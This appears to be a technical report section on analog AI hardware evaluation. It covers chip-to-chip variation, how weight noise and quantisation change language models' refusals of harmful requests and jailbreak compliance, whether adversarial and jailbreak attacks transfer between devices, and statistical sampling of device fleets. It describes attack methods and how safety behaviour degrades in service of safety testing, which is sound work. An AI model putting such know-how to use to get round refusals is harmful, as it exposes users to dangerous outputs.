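Few researchers have given the same test to several physical analog chips of one design. More often they simulate a set of chips by adding different random errors to the weights of one trained network. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden simulated six chips this way, and each kept its own noise pattern from one question to the next. The evidence on refusals and other safety behaviour comes only from digital models and simulations.

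### Shared-weight devices

*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) compared five physical chips, picked at random from the ten made. Each chip holds the same 16-neuron network, which sorts black-and-white pictures of arrows, 8 by 8 pixels, by the direction they point. The network's weights are capacitors of different sizes. The factory fixes those sizes and nobody has to write the weights afterwards, so the differences between chips come mainly from manufacturing. Each chip classified the same 4,078 pictures ten times.

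The software version classified 98.65% of the pictures correctly. The chips' average accuracies were 0.84 to 2.18 percentage points lower. Repeated runs on one chip had a standard deviation of less than 0.14 points, so read noise cannot explain the gap between the best and worst chips. The best chip misclassified about 2.2% of the pictures and the worst about 3.5%. An evaluator who tested only the best chip would have underestimated the worst chip's error rate by more than a third.

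Individual answers varied more than the totals. For 9.7% of the pictures, at least one of the 50 runs gave a different answer from the software. Each neuron compares two voltages and outputs a 1 or a 0, and most of the wrong outputs came from comparisons that were nearly tied in the software model. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulations of many copies of one network on imperfect arrays of resistive memory. On a simple two-class problem, the copies varied most near the boundary between the classes, and no data point got the right label from every copy.

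IBM's researchers have published results for larger networks on phase-change memory, but mostly for one chip at a time. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019), an image classifier trained with 4-bit weights lost more than one percentage point of accuracy when the researchers transferred it to the memory. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar classifier got 84.3% of images right on a newer chip, compared with 88.4% in software.

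Lammie and colleagues also simulated their chip 1,000 times with errors that stay fixed once the weights are written, and 1,000 times with noise that changes during use. Both kinds of error reduced average accuracy by the same amount, but the results varied more between simulations when the errors were fixed. Noise that changes largely averages out over a long test, whereas a fixed error affects every image the chip processes. Two chips with the same average amount of error can therefore score differently however long the evaluator tests them.

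For language models, the closest thing to a test of many devices is a simulation by Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*. They simulated the writing errors of one of IBM's phase-change chips in Phi-3-mini (more than 3 billion parameters) and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They repeated each test with ten random draws of the errors, each representing one freshly written device. They then retrained both models with simulated noise and tested them again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Phi-3-mini, with the spread over the ten draws (presumably one standard deviation).

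| Test | Original model, no noise | Original model, with noise | Noise-trained model, no noise | Noise-trained model, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.9 | 58.5 ± 8.1 | 76.2 | 71.4 ± 1.0 |
| Choosing the right ending (HellaSwag) | 83.5 | 73.4 ± 6.6 | 82.7 | 80.6 ± 0.7 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 69.4 | 63.3 ± 1.6 | 67.2 | 65.1 ± 0.3 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two devices running the original model would differ by about 9 points in mathematics on average. Noise-aware training cuts that to about 1 point. It also lowers the noiseless score a little, though part of that loss comes from limits on converter precision that Büchel and colleagues included only for the retrained model. Devices can score similarly and still perform badly. The original Llama-3.2-1B's mathematics score fell from 45.8% to 22.6%, with a spread of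 only ±1.7.

These figures probably understate the variation in a real fleet. Büchel and colleagues simulated the error that remains after program and verify, which largely corrects for manufacturing differences between memory cells, so their ten draws could represent one chip rewritten ten times as easily as ten different chips. Real chips would also differ in their wires and converters, and calibration removes only some of those differences.

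How much a weight error matters also depends on the network. *CorrectNet* (Eldebiky, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated random variation by multiplying each weight by *e*<sup>θ</sup>, with θ drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution. A deep image classifier lost more accuracy than a shallow one, because each layer can amplify the errors it receives. If a layer enlarges the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most *k*, a series of layers amplifies an error by at most the product of their *k* values. With 16 layers and a *k* of 1.1, that limit is 4.6. *CorrectNet* trained networks to keep *k* at or below 1 and added small digital layers to correct the remaining error. In simulation, this restored more than 95% of the original accuracy, even in a case where variation had reduced accuracy to 1.69%.

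Language models can amplify hardware errors in another way, because most of them produce one token at a time and don't revise it. An error that changes an early token can alter everything after it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared a model of this kind, Llama-3-8B, with a diffusion language model, LLaDA-8B, which fills in a passage over many rounds and can leave uncertain words until later. The main matrix multiplications ran on 16 physical flash chips, and the rest of the computation ran digitally. On school mathematics, Llama's score fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, and LLaDA's from 70.2% to 62.8%. Doubling the number of rounds from 256 to 512 reduced LLaDA's loss to about 3 points but also doubled the time and energy per answer.

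The 16 chips in that experiment worked together as one device, so the result shows only how far that cluster fell short of its software version. A second cluster would have different errors and could do better or worse. An evaluator should count such a cluster as one unit, however many chips it contains.

### Tuned devices

Developers can reduce the differences by adjusting each device after manufacture. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes an early example on BrainScaleS, a wafer-sized analog system. The researchers trained a network in software, transferred it to the wafer and continued training it there, so that the updates accounted for the wafer's actual behaviour. After several tens of rounds, the network was nearly as accurate on the wafer as in software.

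Wan and colleagues, who presented the NeuRRAM chip in 2022, used a more gradual method. They wrote one layer of a network into the chip's resistive memory, measured the outputs, and retrained the remaining layers in software on those outputs, so the later layers learned to compensate for flaws in the earlier ones. Then they wrote the next layer and repeated the process. *Hardware-conscious Software Training for Deep Neural Network Inference Accelerator Chips* (2026) takes a related approach on ten simulated chips that classify iris flowers. Its training calculation includes the gain and offset error of every amplifier.

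These studies measured accuracy, which the tuning was meant to improve. Tuning trains every device towards the right answers on the tuning data, so the devices' scores on similar data should become more alike. On other inputs the devices could become less alike, because they now have different weights as well as different flaws. Testing this would require tuning several devices separately and comparing them on inputs unrelated to the tuning. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a language model on physical chips.

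The choice of tuning data could also affect safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) describes a digital experiment that evaluators could adapt. The researchers quantise a language model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, and in some cases fine-tune it at the same time. The data they use for this is either ordinary tasks, ten examples that encourage obedience, or openly harmful instructions. They then count how often the model complies with harmful requests. A developer that tuned every device only on ordinary tasks would need to check that each device still refused the requests it had refused before tuning.

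### Individually trained devices

The most direct evidence that learned weights can depend on one chip's flaws comes from a prototype of BrainScaleS-2, the successor to BrainScaleS. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, trained its 32 analog neurons to play a simplified version of the video game Pong by moving a paddle under a ball. The chip strengthened connections that led to a reward. Some neurons need more input than others to fire, so the weights for unrewarded moves settled at different values, each just below the level at which that neuron would fire.

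Wunderlich and colleagues then switched learning off and kept the learned weights, but randomly changed which physical neuron filled which role. Before the change, the paddle was in the right place for 85% of ball positions. Over 100 random changes, that fell to 47% on average. When they switched learning back on for 50,000 rounds, which took about 25 seconds, performance recovered to 81%.

This experiment imitated a move to another chip using only one chip. A second chip could also differ in its average properties, not just in the position of its flaws, which would make the loss larger. However, the researchers had not calibrated the neurons individually for this test. Calibration makes neurons more alike, so a network trained on calibrated neurons would probably lose less when moved.

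Wunderlich and colleagues did use three physical chips for another test, in which they transferred settings for the neurons and synapses instead of trained weights. They optimised one set of settings on each chip, then trained every chip from scratch with each of the three sets, running 200 trials for each of the nine combinations. Every chip learned the game with every set, though one chip did slightly better than the others. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that one chip could serve as a drop-in replacement for another. That is true if the replacement will be trained again, but an evaluator who had tested the first chip's trained network would still have to test the replacement.

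Training on a chip does not always tie a network to it so closely. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) compares networks after transfer to another memristor chip. It appears to simulate the transfer by introducing errors when the weights are written. Networks trained entirely in software lost a lot of accuracy, while an image classifier trained partly on memristors lost less than 2%. Exposure to the hardware's errors during training probably had much the same effect as noise-aware training. Evaluators therefore cannot tell from the training method alone whether a network will stay accurate after a transfer, and should ask the developer to demonstrate that it does.

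Devices with identical hardware could still perform differently after training. When Wunderlich and colleagues trained one calibrated chip 100 times, its performance averaged 93% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Some of the variation among individually trained devices would therefore come from chance during training. Training can also bring the scores of mismatched hardware very close together. Three mismatched transistor circuits simulated by Pandey and colleagues all reached 96.9%.

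Cultured neurons vary far more. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006) followed 58 cultures of cortical neurons, grown at different densities, for five weeks. The interval between bursts of firing ranged from 1 to 300 seconds. The firing patterns also kept changing as the cultures aged, so an evaluator would have to test each culture repeatedly to separate differences between cultures from differences in age.

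### Whether equal accuracy implies equal safety behaviour

A training procedure can produce many different models that do equally well on an ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification* in a 2020 paper on the credibility of machine learning. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. Models in a group had matching scores on ordinary test data but different scores on stress tests, such as recognising objects in distorted pictures. The training data had not determined how the models should handle those inputs, so how they handled them depended on chance.

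Individually trained devices have the same problem, and their hardware flaws add another source of random variation. Underspecification does not strictly apply to shared-weight devices, because their errors arise after training. But the practical question is similar, since an accuracy test may miss an error that mainly affects refusals.

Quantised digital models show that a model can refuse far fewer harmful requests without a comparable drop in text quality. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 51 combinations of language model and number format. In nine of them, a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B, the quality score rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68 points.

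The size of those losses does not carry over to analog chips. Seven of the nine cases came from two quantisation methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample data to choose the rounded weights. Errors in writing an analog cell do not arise this way. But a check of general quality can miss a large change in refusals on analog chips too.

Büchel and colleagues provide evidence closer to analog hardware. They tested their simulated devices on XSTest, which contains 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound suspicious, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The figures are percentages of requests the devices refused.

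| Model | Harmful, no noise | Harmful, with noise | Harmless, no noise | Harmless, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 82.0 | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 18.4 | 11.4 ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, noise-trained | 81.5 | 80.7 ± 2.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 77.0 | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, noise-trained | 88.5 | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 16.4 | 16.7 ± 4.3 |

The original Llama-3.2-1B is the most worrying case because its refusals of harmful requests varied by almost 9 points between draws, while its scores on the three accuracy tests varied by less than 2. An evaluator who measured only accuracy could conclude that such devices were nearly uniform, even though some refused far more harmful requests than others.

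Part of the difference could be due to the small number of requests, since a few changed answers have a larger effect on a short test than on a long one. But this cannot explain all of it. If noise affected each of 200 requests independently, and the device refused 79% of them on average, the standard deviation of the refusal rate would be at most

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 200) = 2.9 percentage points

The observed spread is three times as large, so the noise must have made some simulated devices more likely to refuse in general. The same calculation for the original Phi-3-mini gives a limit of 3.1 points, less than half the observed 6.7. For the two noise-trained models, the spread in refusals of harmful requests is no larger than independent changes could produce. Noise-aware training therefore seems to make both refusals and accuracy more uniform, although ten draws give only a rough estimate of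 the spread.

### What small weight errors do to refusals

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated the effects of one particular error from those of random errors in general, using three digital chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Quantising Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits reduced its compliance with jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, from 45.0% to 34.8%. Kaya then made six further versions, each with random weight errors of the same overall size as the rounding errors from quantisation. Three had the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and three had normally distributed noise.

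| Random errors | Change in compliance, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Shuffled rounding errors | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Normally distributed noise | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six changes average about −1 point, with a standard deviation of 5. If these versions were six analog devices written from the same file, the most compliant would accept 51.5% of the jailbreak prompts and the least compliant 37.7%. An evaluator who picked one device at random could get either. Kaya's choice of 400 prompts probably accounts for only about 2 of the 5 points of spread.

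When Kaya scaled the real rounding error from a reversed version to twice its size, compliance changed almost in proportion. Half the error reduced compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the probabilities that the model assigned to ordinary text. Developers often use those probabilities as a quick check that compression has done no harm, and the check would probably have missed this change. The 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply safer.

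A fleet of shared-weight devices would have both shared and device-specific errors. If every chip has 16 conductance levels and the developer rounds the weights to them in the same way, the rounding shifts the behaviour of the whole fleet. Errors in writing the cells then make individual devices differ from one another. An evaluator with one device can observe only the combined effect, but comparing several devices with the original digital model would show both kinds of error.

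The random versions imitate analog devices reasonably well in some respects. Their weight errors, like writing errors, differ from version to version and stay fixed during the test. The size of the errors is also plausible, because Büchel and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding reduced the noise-trained models' average accuracy about as much as simulated phase-change noise did. But on a real chip, errors can affect whole columns or regions together, and Kaya's main finding is that the pattern of the errors matters. Independent random errors could therefore give the wrong spread. The digital tests also had no drift or read noise.

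*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) approximates read noise a little more closely by adding noise to a model's internal activity as well as its weights. Both kinds of noise made attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeed more often, and stronger noise in the internal activity did more damage. Further training to make the model's safety behaviour robust reduced the attacks' success rate in most noisy settings. The rise in successful attacks under noise differs from the results for Kaya's random versions, in which increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. The studies used different models and noise, and Büchel and colleagues' results suggest that the model matters, because noise on average made the original Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests but had little effect on Llama-3.2-1B.

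Results for the same model can also conflict. Kadadekar reports that AWQ and GPTQ each reduced Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by more than 20 points. In Kaya's tests, AWQ barely changed the same model's compliance, and GPTQ reduced it. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests, Kaya used jailbreaks, and they quantised the model with different software. Evaluators should not expect to predict an untested device's refusals from the name of its memory technology or the size of its errors.

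Measuring internal activity may not give evaluators with white-box access a reliable shortcut. Earlier research found that one direction in a chat model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Kaya found that quantisation moved activity along that direction as expected, but similar movements occurred in versions that behaved normally. Kadadekar had more success with a simple check on the opening words of refusals, which become more varied as a model refuses less often. The check flagged all nine dangerous cases and one borderline case, and cleared about half of the quantised versions. Kadadekar set it up using the same data, so an evaluator would have to recalibrate it for a new design, and could then use it only to decide which devices to examine first.

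No published study seems to have measured refusals, or any other safety behaviour of a language model, on several physical analog devices of the same design. The experiment would need no new methods. A developer could write one chat model to ten devices, and an evaluator could give each device the same harmful and harmless requests several times to separate read noise from lasting differences between the devices.

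### Whether an attack found on one device works on another

Attackers can fool an image classifier with an adversarial input, a picture with changes often too small for people to notice. If the same picture fools every device of a design, one successful attack endangers the whole fleet. If it fools only one device, an evaluator who sees it fail on a second device learns little about how vulnerable that second device is.

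Lammie and colleagues attacked their image classifier on one physical phase-change chip. They first made adversarial images on a simulation of the chip. These images fooled the chip less often than comparable attacks fooled digital versions of the classifier. They then assumed the attacker had full access to the hardware. They estimated the chip's effective weights by fitting them to its measured inputs and outputs, and used the estimates to improve the images. These attacks worked better than those made on the simulation, but still not as well as attacks on a digital accelerator.

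Attacks made for one chip would probably also work on another chip with the same weights, though less often. Lammie and colleagues conclude that such attacks are specific to one piece of hardware and therefore of little use against many devices at once, but they do not report trying them on a second chip. Their own results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, because pictures made on the simulation fooled the physical chip some of the time, about as often as the simulation predicted, even though the two had different random errors.

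Jailbreak prompts may carry over better, since they do not usually depend on tiny, precisely calculated changes. Kaya tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B and found that its overall compliance did not differ significantly from the original's, but the outcome changed for 11.5% of the jailbreak prompts. If analog devices with shared weights behave similarly, most prompts that work on one will work on the others, but each device will have some weaknesses of its own.

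When an attack succeeds on one device, evaluators should therefore try it on the others they have. They should also search for new attacks on each device. This search matters more for individually trained devices, because they don't share weights that would make an attack on one work on another.

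## Calculating what a sample of devices shows about the rest

Evaluators can rarely test every device that a claim covers, so they test some and calculate what the results imply about the others. They use ordinary statistical methods, developed largely for manufacturing and medicine. Nobody has built a fleet of large device-bound models, so the failure rates in the worked examples are invented, and the evidence on unlucky combinations of small errors comes from simulated chips.

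### Which devices a sample can represent

Every calculation of this kind assumes that the tested devices were picked at random from all the devices the claim covers, so that each had the same chance of being picked, whatever its quality. If the developer chose which devices to test, their passing shows almost nothing about the rest.

A fairly picked sample supports statistical conclusions only about the production batches it was drawn from. Deming (2020), in *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, distinguishes *enumerative* studies from *analytic* ones. An enumerative study estimates how many units in an existing, listed set have some property, as when a buyer works out a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study is a basis for changing a process to improve future products, and Deming's examples include tests of drugs and wheat varieties. Random selection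 justifies the statistical calculation only in an enumerative study. Even an evaluator who tested every device made in March would have no statistical guarantee about April's, because the factory might have changed its supplier of memory cells or the way it writes the weights. To extend the result to April, the evaluator needs either an engineering argument that nothing important has changed or a new sample from April.

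Devices can also change after delivery. A random sample taken as devices leave the factory represents the fleet on that day, but a year later some units have run hot, some have answered a hundred times as many questions as others, and any that kept learning have learned from different customers. To account for these changes, an evaluator can sample at random from the devices in use. The list used for sampling then also has to include units that customers have returned or scrapped, since leaving them out would make the fleet look better than it was.

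### What a run of passes rules out

The simplest result is that every tested device passed. Suppose a share *p* of a large fleet is faulty, meaning that those devices would fail the evaluator's test. A randomly chosen device passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The evaluator looks for the largest *p* that could still produce such a run at least 5% of the time:

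(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is the upper bound on the faulty share at 95% confidence.

| Devices tested, all passing | Share of the fleet that could still be faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One passing device is therefore very weak evidence about the others. If 95% of the fleet were faulty, an evaluator picking a unit at random would still get a good one one time in 20.

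Quality engineers call the same formula the success run theorem. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives it as *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *C* is the confidence and *R* the share of good units. In its example, 22 passes without a failure support the claim, at 90% confidence, that at least 90% of units are good. For larger samples, the 3/*n* shortcut for repeated attempts on one device also works. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

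Hardware testers routinely make this kind of calculation. Electronics Cooling's *Statistics Corner A Failure to Fail* (2025) describes 25 soldered components that went through 3,600 cycles of heating and cooling without growing tin whiskers, fine metal filaments that can cause short circuits. It puts their reliability at 92% with 90% confidence (the formula above gives 91%). Other combinations of parts had as many as 150 samples, and for those the figure was 98%. Testing six times as many samples therefore reduced the share that might fail from about 8% to 2%.

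If one of 59 devices fails, the upper bound rises from 5% to 7.8%. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure and still claim 5% has to plan for 93 devices from the start. Planning for 59 and testing 34 more after a failure would not support the claim with 95% confidence, because a fleet that is exactly 5% faulty would have two chances to pass and would do so 7.5% of the time.

The bound also depends on the share *s* of faulty devices that the test detects. The bound on the truly faulty share is the figure in the table divided by *s*. Suppose a device counts as faulty if it gives dangerous instructions in at least 1 of every 10,000 attempts, and the evaluator passes only devices with no failure in 30,000 attempts. A device exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so *s* is at least 0.95 and 59 passes give a bound of 5.2%. If a shorter test detected only half the faulty devices,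 the bound would be 9.9%.

Testing 59 devices that thoroughly takes 1.8 million attempts. At 30 seconds an attempt, the tests take about ten days if all the devices run at once, or more than a year and a half if the evaluator has only one test bench. For very large devices, the number of units is the bigger obstacle. A machine built from 12,500 analog chips counts as one unit, so 59 such machines would contain 737,500 chips.

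### Small fleets

The formula assumes a fleet so large that removing the tested devices makes no difference. In a small fleet, each good device the evaluator finds is one fewer that could be faulty. Suppose there are 100 devices and six are faulty. The probability that a random 39 include none of the six is

C(61, 6) / C(100, 6) = 4.7%

where C(61, 6) is the number of ways to place the six faulty devices among the 61 untested ones and C(100, 6) the number of ways to place them anywhere. Since 4.7% is below 5%, the evaluator can rule out six. Five faulty devices would escape 7.9% of the time, so the supported claim is "at most five faulty". With a very large fleet, it would take 59 passes to support the same 5%.

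All 39 tested devices passed, so any faulty ones are among the other 61, and as many as 8% of those could be faulty. The figure for the whole fleet therefore understates the risk to a buyer who receives an untested device.

Sampling saves less testing as the fleet shrinks. In a fleet of ten, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence has to test eight devices to claim that at most one is faulty, and all ten to claim that none is. Showing that at least 99% of 5,000 devices are good takes 284 passes, only slightly fewer than the 299 needed for an unlimited fleet. The number of devices tested matters much more than the percentage of the fleet they represent.

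### Why more questions to one device do not replace more devices

So far each device has either passed or failed. An evaluator may instead want the design's average failure rate. Asking more questions makes that estimate more precise only up to a point, because a chip's fixed errors affect every answer it gives. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) models part of the error in conductance as a constant shared by all the cells on one die, in addition to variation from cell to cell. Repeating the test on the same die can't average out that constant.

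To put numbers on this, let *B* be the variance of the true failure rate from one device to another, and *W* the variance of a single trial on one device. A device's measured rate over *m* trials differs from the design's average for two reasons. The device itself is untypical, which contributes *B*, and the trials are a limited sample of its behaviour, which contributes *W*/*m*. Averaging over *k* independently chosen devices divides both by *k*:

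variance = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*)

More trials shrink only the second term. However many questions an evaluator puts to one device, the variance never falls below *B*.

If the average failure rate is 1% and the between-device standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, *B* is 0.005<sup>2</sup>, or 0.000025. A trial either fails or doesn't, so *W* is about 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The standard error, the square root of the estimate's variance, measures how far the estimate typically is from the design's true average.

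| Devices | Questions to each | Total questions | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

Dividing the same 100,000 questions among 20 devices makes the estimate more than four times as precise as putting them all to one device. Even 2,000 questions divided among 20 devices give an estimate twice as precise as a million questions put to one. The 100,000 answers from a single device give about the same precision as 400 answers that each came from a different device. The 20 devices can also run at the same time and finish in 42 hours instead of 35 days, which leaves less time for drift.

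An evaluator with one device could easily miss this. The device's 100,000 answers give a standard error of 0.03 percentage points by the usual formula, so the evaluator might report a failure rate between 0.94% and 1.06%. That range is fair for the device tested, but applied to the design, it makes the result look about 16 times as precise as it is.

The data would not reveal the mistake, because one device gives no estimate of *B*. The variation in its answers from question to question is equally consistent with a fleet of near-identical devices and with a fleet in which the next device fails ten times as often. Two devices give an estimate of the spread, but it is almost useless. If failure rates are normally distributed and well measured, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate from five devices, and from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate from 20.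 The variance of the measured rates also includes *W*/*m*, which the evaluator should subtract to estimate *B*.

If acquiring and setting up one more device costs as much as asking *c* questions, an evaluator gets the most precise estimate for a given budget by asking each device about √(*cW*/*B*) questions. In the example, with *c* at 10,000, that is about 2,000. Once each device has been asked that many, any further money is better spent on another device than on more questions.

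Suppose the average failure rate also varies between batches, adding a third level of variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If all 20 devices come from one batch, they share that batch's deviation from the overall average, and the standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.32 points. Taking five devices from each of four batches reduces it to 0.19 points. Where possible, an evaluator should therefore test a few devices from each of many production runs. The same reasoning applies to devices that were trained individually but on the same data.

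These calculations apply to claims about a design or fleet. If the evaluator needs to know about one particular device, perhaps because it is the only one, *B* is irrelevant and asking that device more questions helps.

### Limits that cover most of the fleet

A precise average can hide bad devices. A fleet's failure rate might average 1% because every device fails 1% of the time, or because nine in ten never fail and the tenth fails 10% of the time. A regulator who cares about the tenth device needs a *tolerance limit*, a value that a stated share of devices stays below, with a stated confidence. As the sample grows, a confidence interval for the average narrows towards a single point, while a tolerance limit approaches the true value that the stated share of the fleet stays below.

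The safest method makes no assumption about how failure rates are distributed. The evaluator tests 59 devices and takes the highest failure rate among them. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of the fleet has a failure rate no higher than that. The reasoning is the same as for a run of passes, with "worse than the worst device tested" in place of "faulty". With only 20 devices tested, the evaluator can be 95% confident about only 86% of the fleet.

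With fewer devices, an evaluator can assume that failure rates follow a normal distribution and set a limit by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average. For the limit to cover 95% of devices with 95% confidence, the multiple is 4.2 for five devices, 2.9 for ten and 2.4 for 20. It would be 1.64 if the evaluator knew the average and standard deviation exactly, but it is larger because the evaluator must estimate both from the sample. With a measured average of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the limit is 2.2% for 20 devices and 3.1% for five.

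The assumption that failure rates are normally distributed is doubtful here. A normal distribution with that average and spread implies that about 2% of devices have a failure rate below zero, which is impossible. This error is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the distribution may also be wrong at the upper end, where a few devices with a cluster of stuck cells might fail far more often than any smooth curve predicts. If 3% of a fleet had such a defect, a random sample of 20 devices would include none of them 54% of the time, and the limit calculated from that sample would not reflect the defect. Analysing the logarithms of the failure rates avoids the impossible values but does not account for a separate group of bad devices. For a safety claim, the method based on the worst tested device is preferable if the evaluator can get enough devices.

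### Using evidence from earlier devices

Few developers will supply 59 copies of an expensive machine. An evaluator may, however, have evidence from an earlier version of the design, which Bayesian statistics can combine with results from a smaller sample. Before testing, the evaluator assigns a probability to each possible share of faulty devices (the *prior*), then updates those probabilities with the new results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applies this approach to cases with no observed failures, where the standard formula for confidence bounds does not work.

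If the evaluator initially treats every faulty share from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then after *n* passes with no failures there is a 95% probability that the true share is below 1 − 0.05<sup>1/(*n*+1)</sup>. The evaluator can add passes by earlier devices to *n*, counting each as a full pass or as a fraction of one. Suppose 40 devices of the previous version and 19 of the new one have all passed.

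| Value given to each earlier pass | Upper limit on the faulty share |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| One-tenth of a new pass | 11.7% |
| Half a new pass | 7.2% |
| The same as a new pass | 4.9% |

Every row uses the same 19 new devices. The limit falls from 14% to 5% depending on how similar the evaluator judges the two versions to be, and the test results cannot settle that. A developer has an obvious reason to argue for counting the earlier evidence at full value. The evaluator should fix the discount before seeing the new results, explain it, and publish both the limit that uses the earlier evidence and the limit that leaves it out. A heavy discount seems right if the developer has changed the memory cells or the training procedure since the earlier version.

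Earlier devices can also supply the missing estimate of *B*. An evaluator with one unit of a new design might measure a failure rate of 1% and borrow a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points from 20 units of the old design. The new design's average failure rate could then plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 2%. A range that ignored *B* would be narrower but would overstate the evaluator's certainty. The wider range assumes that units of the new design vary as much as units of the old one, which readers can dispute.

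The same approach can improve the estimate for a single new unit. Suppose a unit fails 10 of 500 questions, or 2%, in a fleet whose average is known to be 1%. Some of the excess is probably bad luck. The standard method takes a weighted average of the unit's own result and the fleet's average. The unit's result gets a weight of *B*/(*B* + *W*/*m*), here 0.56, which gives an estimate of 1.6%. With 100,000 questions, its weight would be above 0.99. Using this method to explain away a suspicious device's failures would be unwise, because the method assumes that the device belongs to the same population as the others, and a damaged one may not.

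### The worst combination of small errors

A sample shows what is common in a fleet and puts an upper limit on how often rare cases occur, but it doesn't show how bad those cases are. A research group at the University of Notre Dame has looked for the worst case directly. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, which began with *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022). The group starts with a chip written by program and verify, so that no weight is off by more than 0.03, and asks how badly the chip could perform if these small, permitted errors fell in the most damaging combination.

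Yan, Hu and Shi compared two ways of looking for the worst accuracy a chip could have with weight errors inside the limit. First, they simulated 100,000 chips with random errors and recorded the lowest accuracy they found. Then they searched for the errors that would reduce accuracy the most. The number of correct answers changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly, so they used a smooth measure based on the gap between the score for the right category and the highest score for a wrong one. They adjusted all the weight errors step by step to lower the right category's score relative to the wrong ones, with a penalty that kept every error inside the limit. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

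| Network and images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Deliberate search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12 | 97.34 | 7.35 |
| ResNet-18, 10 categories | 95.14 | 88.77 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, 200 categories | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, 1,000 categories | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.06 |

For the ten-category ResNet-18, the search took 20 minutes and the random simulations took 90 hours. Random simulation can miss the worst case by a wide margin because random errors mostly cancel. If 10,000 weights feed one sum, every input is 1, and each weight is off by 0.03, the total error is typically about 3 when the errors are in random directions, but 300 when they are all in the harmful direction.

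The damaged digit classifier was also more confident on the images it got wrong, averaging 0.90, than on those it got right, averaging 0.47. A rule that accepts only confident answers, such as the one in Yousuf and Lueker-Boden's certificate, would fail on a chip in that state, but counting its errors on fresh images would still reveal the problem.

The usual remedies help only partly. Training with simulated random errors raised the ten-category ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy from 0% to about 33%, and training against the worst errors raised it to about 35%. Writing the weights more precisely works better, but keeping the worst case within five points of normal accuracy required lowering the limit on weight errors from 0.03 to 0.005, which would make writing extremely slow. *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023), a later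 version of the work, reports a training method that improves worst-case accuracy by up to 33%.

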